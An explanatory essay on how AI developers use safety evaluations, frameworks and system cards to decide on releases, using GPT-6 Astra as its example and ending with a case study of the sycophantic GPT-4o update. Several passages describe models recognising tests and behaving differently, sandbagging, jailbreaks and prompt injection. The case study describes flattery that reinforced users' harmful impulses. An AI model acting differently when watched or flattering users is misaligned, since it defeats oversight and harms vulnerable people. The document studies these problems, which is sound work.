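# What Broad Safety Testing Establishes When an AI Company Decides Whether to Release a Model

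## How AI companies use safety evaluations to decide on a release

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous or unwanted behaviour before releasing them to the public. These tests, called safety evaluations, measure what a model can do, or tends to do, that is relevant to possible harm. Developers group them into evaluation categories, each covering one kind of harm or failure, such as biological weapons, deception, bad health advice or jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals). At launch, the developer usually publishes the results in a system card, which Google calls a model card. The card reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that limits harm from a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or restricting access.

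### From training to launch

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. The model is a convenient example because the company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers most of the process from late training to launch.

Testing starts well before a model is finished. A developer can test any of the versions saved during training, which are called checkpoints. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that the testing organisation wrote for an imaginary developer, includes light, partly automated tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before new teams get access. A full assessment follows before the model goes on the market. OpenAI tested Astra in roughly this way. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on August 7, four weeks before launch,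 that Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber ability, the top level in its own scheme, and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. Astra models also had to pass alignment tests and then go through a period of restricted use before most OpenAI staff could have them as coding agents, so the company made an internal release decision before the public one.

In the main round of testing, evaluators work with several versions of the model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risk, received an ordinary pre-release checkpoint of Astra, a "helpful-only" checkpoint that does not refuse biology requests, and two configurations with safeguards in place. Evaluators test the helpful-only version because refusals hide what the model can do. The version customers get may differ from all of these. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) cites a caveat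 in OpenAI's card for an earlier model, o1, that the company tested a near-final version and the production model could perform differently.

OpenAI's own staff ran much of the testing. External evaluators, which are organisations outside the developer that test a model, include SecureBio, METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. Developers build in safeguards through refusal training while the model is still changing, then put monitors, filters and access rules around the finished model. A jailbreak result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the safeguards around the model were on during the test.

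Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff compile the capability results into one report and the evidence on safeguards into another. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. The advisory group has no veto. Company leadership appoints its members and may decide without it, so leadership holds the power to accept the remaining risk.

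### Capability, tendency and safeguards

The tests in those reports address three separate questions: what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work.

Dangerous-capability tests are meant to measure a model's full ability. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on laboratory know-how that outsiders would struggle to find. The warning level is the expert baseline of 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused many of the questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. The gap shows why elicitation matters. Elicitation is testers' effort to bring out everything a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the testers failed to bring out its full ability, so OpenAI treats its capability results as lower bounds. OpenAI also suspects that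 this test is saturated, meaning that models score too high for it to distinguish safe from dangerous levels of ability.

Alignment and refusal tests measure what a model does with its abilities. OpenAI ran Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given Codex, its coding tool, and counted how often a monitor flagged serious misaligned behaviour. The monitor flagged Astra roughly half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The known weakness of such tests is evaluation awareness, meaning that a model recognises it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. Six days after launch, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of limitations, adding that a model with no observed failures is not necessarily reliable across settings.

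To test safeguards, SecureBio sent Astra's protected configuration a mix of harmful and harmless biology requests. It refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also blocked more harmless requests, allowing 95.3% compared with Sol's 99%. About one in six harmful requests still got some kind of answer, though the risk of such answers can vary considerably. OpenAI tolerates such leaks because it thinks an attacker would probably need tailored help over many steps, so refusals, blocks and account bans would together make an attack meaningfully harder. The refusal rate alone cannot confirm that claim about attackers.

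A company may still release a model that tests show to have dangerous capabilities, but the safeguards then have to reduce the risk more. According to Samadi, Meta judged that its Muse Spark model's ability in chemistry and biology was probably high-risk before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable after them. Both judgements can be right, but the second depends heavily on how hard anyone tried to break the safeguards.

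### How a safety framework turns results into a decision

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which capabilities require which safeguards before a model is used or released. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Its biological category shows the reasoning step by step.

Companies start with a threat model, an account of who might cause harm and how. OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. One of its threat models concerns a novice with basic technical training who tries to make a known biological weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that hands-on laboratory skill is the main thing such a person lacks, so its tests include many questions about failed experiments.

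The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its framework requires stronger safeguards. A model reaches "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could. No quiz measures this directly, so OpenAI uses proxy tests, sets a warning score for each, and then judges all the evidence together. Astra scored above the warning score on three of the four tests, two of which may be saturated, and OpenAI decided to treat the model as High as a precaution.

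Developers take precautions because they often cannot show with enough confidence that a model lacks the ability in question. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4 in 2025, so it applied the stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. Ruling out an ability has since become harder. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

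Once a model counts as High in biology, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before external release. To show that it has protected against misuse, the company can argue that users can't extract the dangerous help, that monitors would catch them in time if they did, or that only people it trusts have access. The advisory group then weighs the remaining risk. It can recommend release or ask for more testing, stronger safeguards, or a narrower deployment.

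The standard it applies is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the framework attaches no number to the phrase. In conventional risk management, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe it, an organisation settles how much risk is acceptable at the planning stage and later compares its findings with that criterion. OpenAI's release criterion, the condition that a model and its safeguards must meet before release, is measured at one end and a matter of judgement at the other. (What such wording actually commits a company to had already become a public dispute over an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.)

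The framework is also much narrower than the system card. It tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement, but not teen safety, health advice or most everyday harmful requests. A card can therefore list many categories when only a few are tied to a written threshold. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and left it to usage rules and monitoring. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which covers the related risk of "harmful manipulation" and connects the company's practices to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

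### Absolute and relative criteria

A developer can justify a release by an absolute criterion, arguing that the risk is acceptably low, or by a relative one, arguing that the risk is no greater than with its last model or with models that rivals already offer. Companies mix these criteria freely.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level. A rewrite in February 2026 dropped the promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what other developers do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its chance to do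 safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do in any case from what it recommends for the whole industry.

This argument depends on the factual claim that a pause by one company would leave the world worse off. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation has not yet arisen. Another difficulty is that several leading developers could make the same argument about each other at the same time.

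OpenAI also has a clause about rivals, which lets it adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It may do so only if the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, it says publicly what it is doing, and its own safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) summarised the clause more loosely, as a willingness to consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Remaining more protective than the rival requires little if the rival has hardly any safeguards, so the clause's strictness depends mostly on the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI itself assesses.

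Developers more commonly compare a new model with their own earlier ones. Of the seven points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the public summary for Astra, five rest on comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol or other predecessors. There is a decent reason for this, since running two models through the same test gives some information even if nobody knows what score would be dangerous. But the comparison can't establish whether the older model was safe enough.

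The two kinds of criterion can give different results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated alignment risk as "very low", which passed the absolute criterion, but higher than for previous Sonnet models, which failed the relative one. A month later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which it had already assessed as very low in alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. This comparison saves effort, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. By September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

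Comparisons with earlier models can also determine how much testing a model gets. Under METR's template, if a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", the developer can skip the full reassessment otherwise due every six months and need not give external evaluators the same access to the model.

### The range of decisions

One alternative to full public release is a staged release, in which access starts narrow and widens as evidence comes in. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, and said it hoped to offer models of that ability to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It later did this by releasing one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had blocks on high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5 went to a small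 number of trusted partners with the relevant blocks lifted.

A developer can also keep a model for internal use, but this is not a safe default. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. Limited use by OpenAI's own staff revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access and built new evaluations from those failures.

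A developer can delay a model at any stage. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models meant for release while it hardened its research systems. It kept its largest planned run on hold. A developer can also cancel a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, or withdraw one after launch, as it did with an update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

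### What the public sees

System cards developed from a 2019 proposal by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues that a trained model should come with a short "model card" describing its intended uses, test results and limitations. OpenAI's 2023 card for GPT-4 helped turn this format into an account of why a company was releasing a system with known risks. It relied on vivid examples and described the model's safeguards as limited and in some cases brittle. Thresholds and scorecards became more prominent later, and the 2025 card for Claude 4 was 124 pages long.

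*Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*, an essay from the AI Research Center, distinguishes model cards, which describe a model, from system cards, which describe the whole product built around it, and evaluation reports, which record a particular test. It warns that companies often mix them together. Google DeepMind split its case for Gemini 3 Pro among a model card, a separate safety-framework report and a supplement on methods. Samadi compares such documents to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, although the documents are rarely called that. He judges their quality by whether an outsider can trace how the measured abilities, thresholds and safeguards led to the decision.

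Astra's card is typical of late 2026. It has more than fifty figures, more than twenty tables, sections by outside testers, and a change log in which OpenAI corrected health-advice scores nineteen days after launch. The card summarizes the full safeguards report, which OpenAI kept internal. Readers can judge the breadth of the testing by counting the categories, but it is harder for them to judge the depth, meaning how much time, skill and access went into each category. The UK AI Security Institute examined how easily overseers could monitor Astra's reasoning. It completed four evaluations, none with the model working as an agent, and noted that limited testing time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

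## What passing many tests does and does not show

A working exploit written during a test shows that the model can write one, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those prompts, tools and attempts. Much of what a developer relies on at release is negative evidence, such as the model refusing, not deceiving anyone, or being unable to finish an attack. How much reassurance these results give is partly a matter of arithmetic, which a few invented numbers can illustrate.

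### What a clean result rules out

A model that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a failure rate above zero. If each request is an independent trial and the model fails with probability p, the probability of no failures in n requests is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%, and higher values are treated as implausible. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 requests with no failures, and about 0.1% after 3,000.

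Whether an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate is low enough depends on how the model is used. A service that receives a million requests a day like those tested could fail on 1,000 of them without contradicting the test result. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million trials without a failure, which is feasible for short prompts that a program can score, but not for tasks that take an expert a day to judge.

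The trials also have to be independent. If testers produce 3,000 prompts by rewording 100 scenarios 30 times each, and the model handles all rewordings of a scenario alike, they effectively have closer to 100 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 3%.

A more serious limit is that the bound applies only to situations like the ones in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. The model will probably do about as well on more questions from that set, but real tasks don't come from the set. Test results are an even worse guide when there are attackers, because they search for a request that works instead of drawing one at random. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* (Samadi, 2026) cites a Google DeepMind report on this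 problem in prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Testers who reuse old attacks without adapting them to the defence they are testing can become falsely confident in it.

For dangerous abilities, the main worry is that testers may not try hard enough, which the rule of three does not address. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a common type of memory error. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning software that supplies tools and lets a model work in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Running the original test thousands more times would only have made the 5% estimate more precise.

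Benchmarks often lack even basic statistical analysis. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 published benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Why ten tests may add little to three

Suppose a developer has ten tests for one dangerous trait, such as a readiness to deceive users under pressure, and each test misses the trait 30% of the time when it is present. If the misses are independent, the probability that all ten tests miss it is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. This is why a long list of passes seems trustworthy even though every test is flawed.

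A single cause can make every test miss the trait it looks for. For example, the model might recognise tests and hide the trait in all of them. If there is a 10% chance of such a cause, the chance that every test misses the trait is at least 10%, however many tests the developer adds.

What the developer should believe after a model passes every test depends heavily on whether the tests' misses share a cause or are independent. Suppose that 10% of models like this one have the trait, and that models without it always pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the trait and 900 don't. If the misses share a cause, 10 of the 100 pass every test, as do all 900 without the trait. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 910 chance of having the trait, or about 1.1%. If the misses are independent, the chance is less than one in a million, even though the test results look the same.

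| Tests passed | Chance the trait remains, if misses are independent | Chance the trait remains, with a 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 3.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 10 | under 0.0001% | 1.1% |

With the shared cause, nearly all the benefit comes from about the first three tests. Passing the tests still lowers the chance that the model has the trait from 10% to about 1%. But if the developer could halve the chance of the shared cause, to 5%, three tests would lower the figure to 0.8%, which no number of tests could reach before. For a single trait, then, testing in more depth can help more than adding tests.

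Nobody knows how large the shared cause is for any real model. Plausible candidates include weak elicitation, a common threat model, a common grader and evaluation awareness.

When one team uses the same scaffolding or the same number of attempts across a whole category of tests, any weakness in that elicitation lowers every score. A shared threat model has a similar effect, because every test misses the hazards that nobody thought of. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Barnett and Thiergart add that a language model also trained on genomic data might find biological threats that human experts would miss. Tests can also miss much more ordinary problems. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o over a failure that none of its release tests covered.

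Many tests now use one language model to score another's answers, and the choice of grader, which is easier to overlook, can change the finding. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how the wording around a harmful request changed the responses of 35 open models. Across 140 comparisons, a keyword-matching program found one significant effect, while a language model scoring the responses found 21. If a developer uses the weaker grader for all its refusal tests, the same grading flaws affect every pass.

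### Evaluation awareness

Of the shared causes, safety researchers worry most about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because it could affect tests of very different traits at once. Models can recognise many tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked twelve models to tell evaluations from real use in 746 records of conversations and coding sessions. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest.

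These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test without being asked. Some of the recognition is also shallow. On a similar task, Nayan and colleagues found that several models were mostly recognising the format of the prompts. The best score among their open models fell from 0.714 to 0.622 when the format no longer revealed the answer, as with real questions written in the style of a benchmark.

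A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a release decision only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, models complied with 18% of harmful requests on average. Telling them that a grader would assess the response cut this to about 13%, as one would expect if models behave better when watched. But telling them that the situation was real cut it to about 12%, so observation alone does not explain the lower compliance. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points.

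How a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test seems to depend on what it takes the test to be for. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed a security incident at the UK AI Security Institute, distinguishes two cases. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more because nothing is at stake, so the test exaggerates the danger, while a model that realises it is in an alignment test may behave better, so the test hides the danger. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that one open model, Qwen3-32B, complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the exchange as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of safety.

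Some of the better evidence that awareness of being tested affects a model's behavior comes from altering the model's internals. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic suppressed features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned less often that it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. Suppressing a feature can have side effects, so this doesn't prove that awareness alone had been preventing the misbehavior, but the result is hard to dismiss. OpenAI accepts that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

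*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes models controlling simulated robots, provides weaker evidence. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and 39% when it didn't. This is only a correlation, and the episodes that looked most like tests may have differed in other ways. In one episode, a model wrote that the correct response might be to refuse, guessed that the test probably required it to do the task anyway, and did it. Overall, *SayDo* finds no systematic influence of suspecting a test on outcomes.

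Developers often monitor evaluation awareness by counting how often a model says that it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares this count in safety tests with the count in real traffic, and finds them about the same except in the jailbreak test. The comparison helps identify contrived tests, but a low count is weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested, as the report acknowledges. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that the internal activity of six open models distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which responses would contain one. High counts can also be a problem. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment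 of a frontier model because the model so often said it was being tested.

### False alarms and averages

Real tests sometimes flag safe models by chance, though the discussion so far has assumed that safe models always pass. If each of twenty independent tests does this 5% of the time, a safe model has a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, chance of passing all twenty and about a 64% chance of failing at least one. With fifty tests, the chance of at least one failure rises to about 92%. A developer that refused to release any model with a failed test would rarely release anything, so someone has to decide which failures should block a release.

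One reasonable way to do this is to make each test stricter about what counts as a failure. If each test flags a safe model only 0.25% of the time, at least one of twenty tests will flag it about 5% of the time. However, stricter tests also miss more real problems. Nayan and colleagues made a related correction for their 140 comparisons, about seven of which would otherwise have looked significant by chance. For a release, rerunning the failed test on fresh prompts is often better, because a chance failure seldom repeats.

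Reruns can also be misused, even by people acting in good faith. A dangerous model that a test catches 70% of the time has about a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. A team under pressure to launch may well treat two failures as noise and one pass as the real result. The team can guard against this by deciding before testing how many reruns to allow and how to combine the results. Readers of a system card usually need to know about the failed attempts as much as the final score.

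Averaging scores across categories reduces noise but can hide a serious failure. Suppose an old model behaves safely 97% of the time in each of twenty categories. A new one scores 99% in nineteen of them and 60% in the last, which concerns users at risk of suicide. Its average is 97.05%, slightly higher than the old model's, even though it behaves unsafely with those users 40% of the time. Good health advice also does not offset help with a weapon. The lowest score in a system card is therefore often more informative than the average.

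### Whether the categories measure different things

A long list of test categories amounts to a long list of separate checks only if each test measures what its name suggests, which social scientists call construct validity, and the tests measure different things. Researchers have examined both conditions, mostly on public benchmarks, and the results are not very encouraging.

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the benchmarks had a definition of what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks were often meant to measure ideas such as "harmlessness", which have no settled definition. Just over half had any evidence of validity, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Developers' private tests may be better, but outsiders can seldom check.

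In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues gave an early warning that safety scores might be measuring something other than safety. They computed a general capability score for each of 26 chat models and checked how closely safety benchmarks followed it. ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, had a correlation of 82% with general capability, and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, had 81%. For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A developer could therefore improve its "ethics" and "truthfulness" scores by training a bigger model, without doing any safety work. But the common bias tests correlated only weakly with capability, and more capable models did worse on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models are now very old, so the figures matter less than the method.

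In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used 56 benchmarks and 53 models to test whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in a similar order, as they should if they measure the same thing. Capability benchmarks mostly did, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, the correlations between benchmarks were frequently near zero or negative. Passing one refusal test may therefore be weak evidence that a model would pass another.

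Some tests also seemed to measure something other than what their labels indicated. One widely used bias test, BBQ, includes questions such as who is strong, Maria or John, when the only information given is that both go to the gym. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings on BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. According to Desai and colleagues, BBQ is often the only bias benchmark reported for recent commercial releases.

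Their most relevant finding for the shared-cause problem is that, among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, whether two benchmarks both used a language model as grader predicted similar rankings better than whether they tested the same concept. This is evidence that a common method can affect the results of supposedly separate tests. It does not show that such tests miss the same dangerous trait in the same model, which the earlier calculation assumed. Desai and colleagues also warn against treating every weak correlation as a fault, because safety depends on the task and the user, and two good tests of refusal may cover different parts of it. Refusal and over-refusal (rejecting harmless requests) were strongly negatively correlated, as they should be, so reporting both adds information.

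### How much evaluations can support

Barnett and Thiergart, both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, agree with OpenAI that evaluations establish a lower bound on a model's abilities. But they think even well-designed evaluations cannot establish an upper bound, because testers have no principled way to tell when they have brought out everything a model can do.

They also doubt that tests can reliably warn of future abilities. Developers hope that a milder "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one and leave time to prepare. But the gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or a single advance might produce both at once.

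Their argument is less absolute for misuse by people, because testers only have to find more of what a model can do than an attacker would. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only version, as long as nobody steals or publishes the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart consider this standard achievable in principle against amateurs and much harder to meet against states. They think that evaluations in 2024, when they were writing, didn't meet it.

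A misaligned model acting on its own might use abilities that no tester found, or deliberately underperform on tests. Testers can set up situations that tempt a model to misbehave. If it does, that is strong evidence of a problem, but good behaviour is not robust evidence that the model is aligned.

The claim about upper bounds seems right if it means that tests cannot prove one, but too strong if it means that clean results are nearly worthless. In the invented example above, passing ten tests cut the chance of a dangerous trait from 10% to 1.1%, even with a serious shared cause. A 1.1% chance might be acceptable if the trait is a habit of giving clumsy legal advice, but it would be alarming if the trait is an ability to help start a pandemic. Clean results tend to be least sufficient where the stakes are highest, which supports the precautions OpenAI and Anthropic have taken over biology.

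There is also a strong case for breadth, which the shared-cause calculation leaves out because it concerned ten tests for one trait. Many faults have little to do with one another. Suppose there are twenty possible faults, each 2% likely, which gives a model a 33% chance of having at least one. A developer runs one mediocre test for each, which catches its fault 70% of the time, and the model passes them all. The chance that a fault remains is now about 11%. If the developer had instead run perfect tests for five of the faults and ignored the other fifteen, the chance would still be about 26%, so breadth is clearly better here. But this calculation treats all faults as equally bad. If one of the twenty could kill thousands of people, concentrating on it might well be the better choice.

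Broad testing is particularly good at catching regressions, where a new version does worse than the old one. If failures on the same 1,000 prompts rise from 20 to 50, the change is too large to be luck. Many flaws in the test cancel out in this comparison, since an overly strict grader, for example, affects both versions' scores. Evaluation awareness may not cancel out, because newer models are better at recognising tests. A better score could then mean that the new model is safer, or only that it more often recognises when it is being tested and behaves accordingly.

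Broad testing also reveals failures that nobody was looking for, and a single clear failure is useful evidence even if the search was not thorough. Broad testing also helps developers decide where to put safeguards. For example, a model that is harmless in most areas but unusually good at finding software flaws probably needs strict access rules for cyber work, whereas making it refuse more requests in general would mostly annoy people. These uses do not require the test results to prove that the model is safe.

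### What a safety case adds

A release decision requires some claim about safety, which a list of scores doesn't contain. Samadi's example is the persuasion section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o. In text, the model "marginally" crossed OpenAI's threshold for medium risk, while in voice its risk stayed low. The published scorecard read "Medium". The label may be fair, but combining the two results required a judgment that a reader can't follow from the label alone. Samadi suggests checking what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, whether safeguards were on, and what uncertainty remained.

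A safety case sets out that reasoning as an argument. A developer might claim that releasing a model will not meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon. It could argue that the model lacks the skill, that filters would block the help, or that monitors would catch the user in time. Each of these arguments rests on further assumptions. The first assumes that testers drew out the model's full ability, and the second that real attackers are no better at getting past the filters than the testers were.

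When the case is written out like this, a reviewer can challenge specific steps. If the same language model graded the tests of both the filters and the monitors, the two sets of results are not independent evidence, and the reviewer can ask for human checks on a sample. Passes in a category that supports no part of the argument shouldn't raise anyone's confidence in this claim, though the category may still be worth testing. The reviewer can also see which steps no test supports, which a table of results would not show because it lists only the tests that were run.

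Barnett and Thiergart note that safety cases often assume that a model which doesn't show an ability in tests probably can't cause harm with it, and that warning signs will appear before dangerous abilities do. The objections already described apply to both assumptions. Li and colleagues argue that any safety case built on tests that models can recognise as tests must allow for models behaving differently in real use. They recommend that developers report how recognisable each test is alongside its result.

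A safety case creates no new evidence, and a company that wants to launch can write a persuasive bad one. But writing one makes the weak steps in the argument visible. *Declare and Justify* (2024), an earlier paper by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes that regulators require developers to state and justify every such assumption, and that development halt if they can't. Applied literally, this would probably stop most frontier releases today, because no developer has a well-supported estimate of how often evaluation awareness hides a dangerous trait.

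## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which passed its tests and was withdrawn

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later because it was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, published on April 29, attributed the problem to a focus on short-term user feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin". Willison (2025) preferred OpenAI's second explanation, which he compared to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

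That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), covers the training, the tests and the launch decision, and explains why the company came to see flattery as a safety problem. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Much of the other available information comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

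### What changed in training

For each update to GPT-4o, OpenAI tried many small changes to the training process separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, it used several reward signals to score the model's answers on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The model's behaviour therefore depended on how much weight each signal got.

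The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the user ratings probably made the shift worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If so, only tests of the combined model could have revealed the problem.

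### What the checks showed

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour.

OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned malicious users trying to cause direct harm. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. It had some tests for deception and hallucination (made-up facts), but used them more to track progress than to block a release. The update did well on the safety tests. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that only the versions with the highest intelligence and safety scores went on to user trials. A sycophantic model can pass such tests easily, because a person who wants praise for a bad business plan is not asking for anything a model should refuse.

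In the user trials, known as A/B tests, OpenAI gave a small share of users a new version and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. One version, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily.

The only warning came from hands-on testing, which staff call a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model before launch. Some of them said this model felt slightly off.

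Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and prolong conversations, and that three employees described a Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy. These accounts could both be true if staff discussed the problem but did not record it as a test finding. In that case, the company would have had the information but no procedure requiring anyone to act on it.

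None of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy, so the update's many passing results gave no evidence about it. The problem was already known. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was also researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

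### Why user approval was weak evidence

OpenAI had to decide whether a few testers' subjective impressions were reason enough to hold back a model with good scores and happy users. It released the model, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI had a reasonable case for launching, because the warning was vague and a company that lets its staff's taste overrule its customers' will sometimes withhold a better product. But user approval was a poor check on this update because the training had rewarded user approval. If people like flattery, a flattering model will do well in both the training and the trial, so the trial result was hardly independent evidence that the training had gone well.

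Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of updates are badly sycophantic, and that these win their user trials 80% of the time, compared with 50% for sound updates. A win then raises the chance that an update is sycophantic from 10% to about 15%. Suppose also that testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 10% of sound ones. If an update wins its trial but makes the testers uneasy, the chance that it is sycophantic is about 52%. If testers feel uneasy about half of all sound updates, however, that chance is only about 18%. A vague warning can therefore outweigh a good trial result, but only if testers don't raise false alarms too often. OpenAI's post-mortems include no record of how often its testers had raised false alarms.

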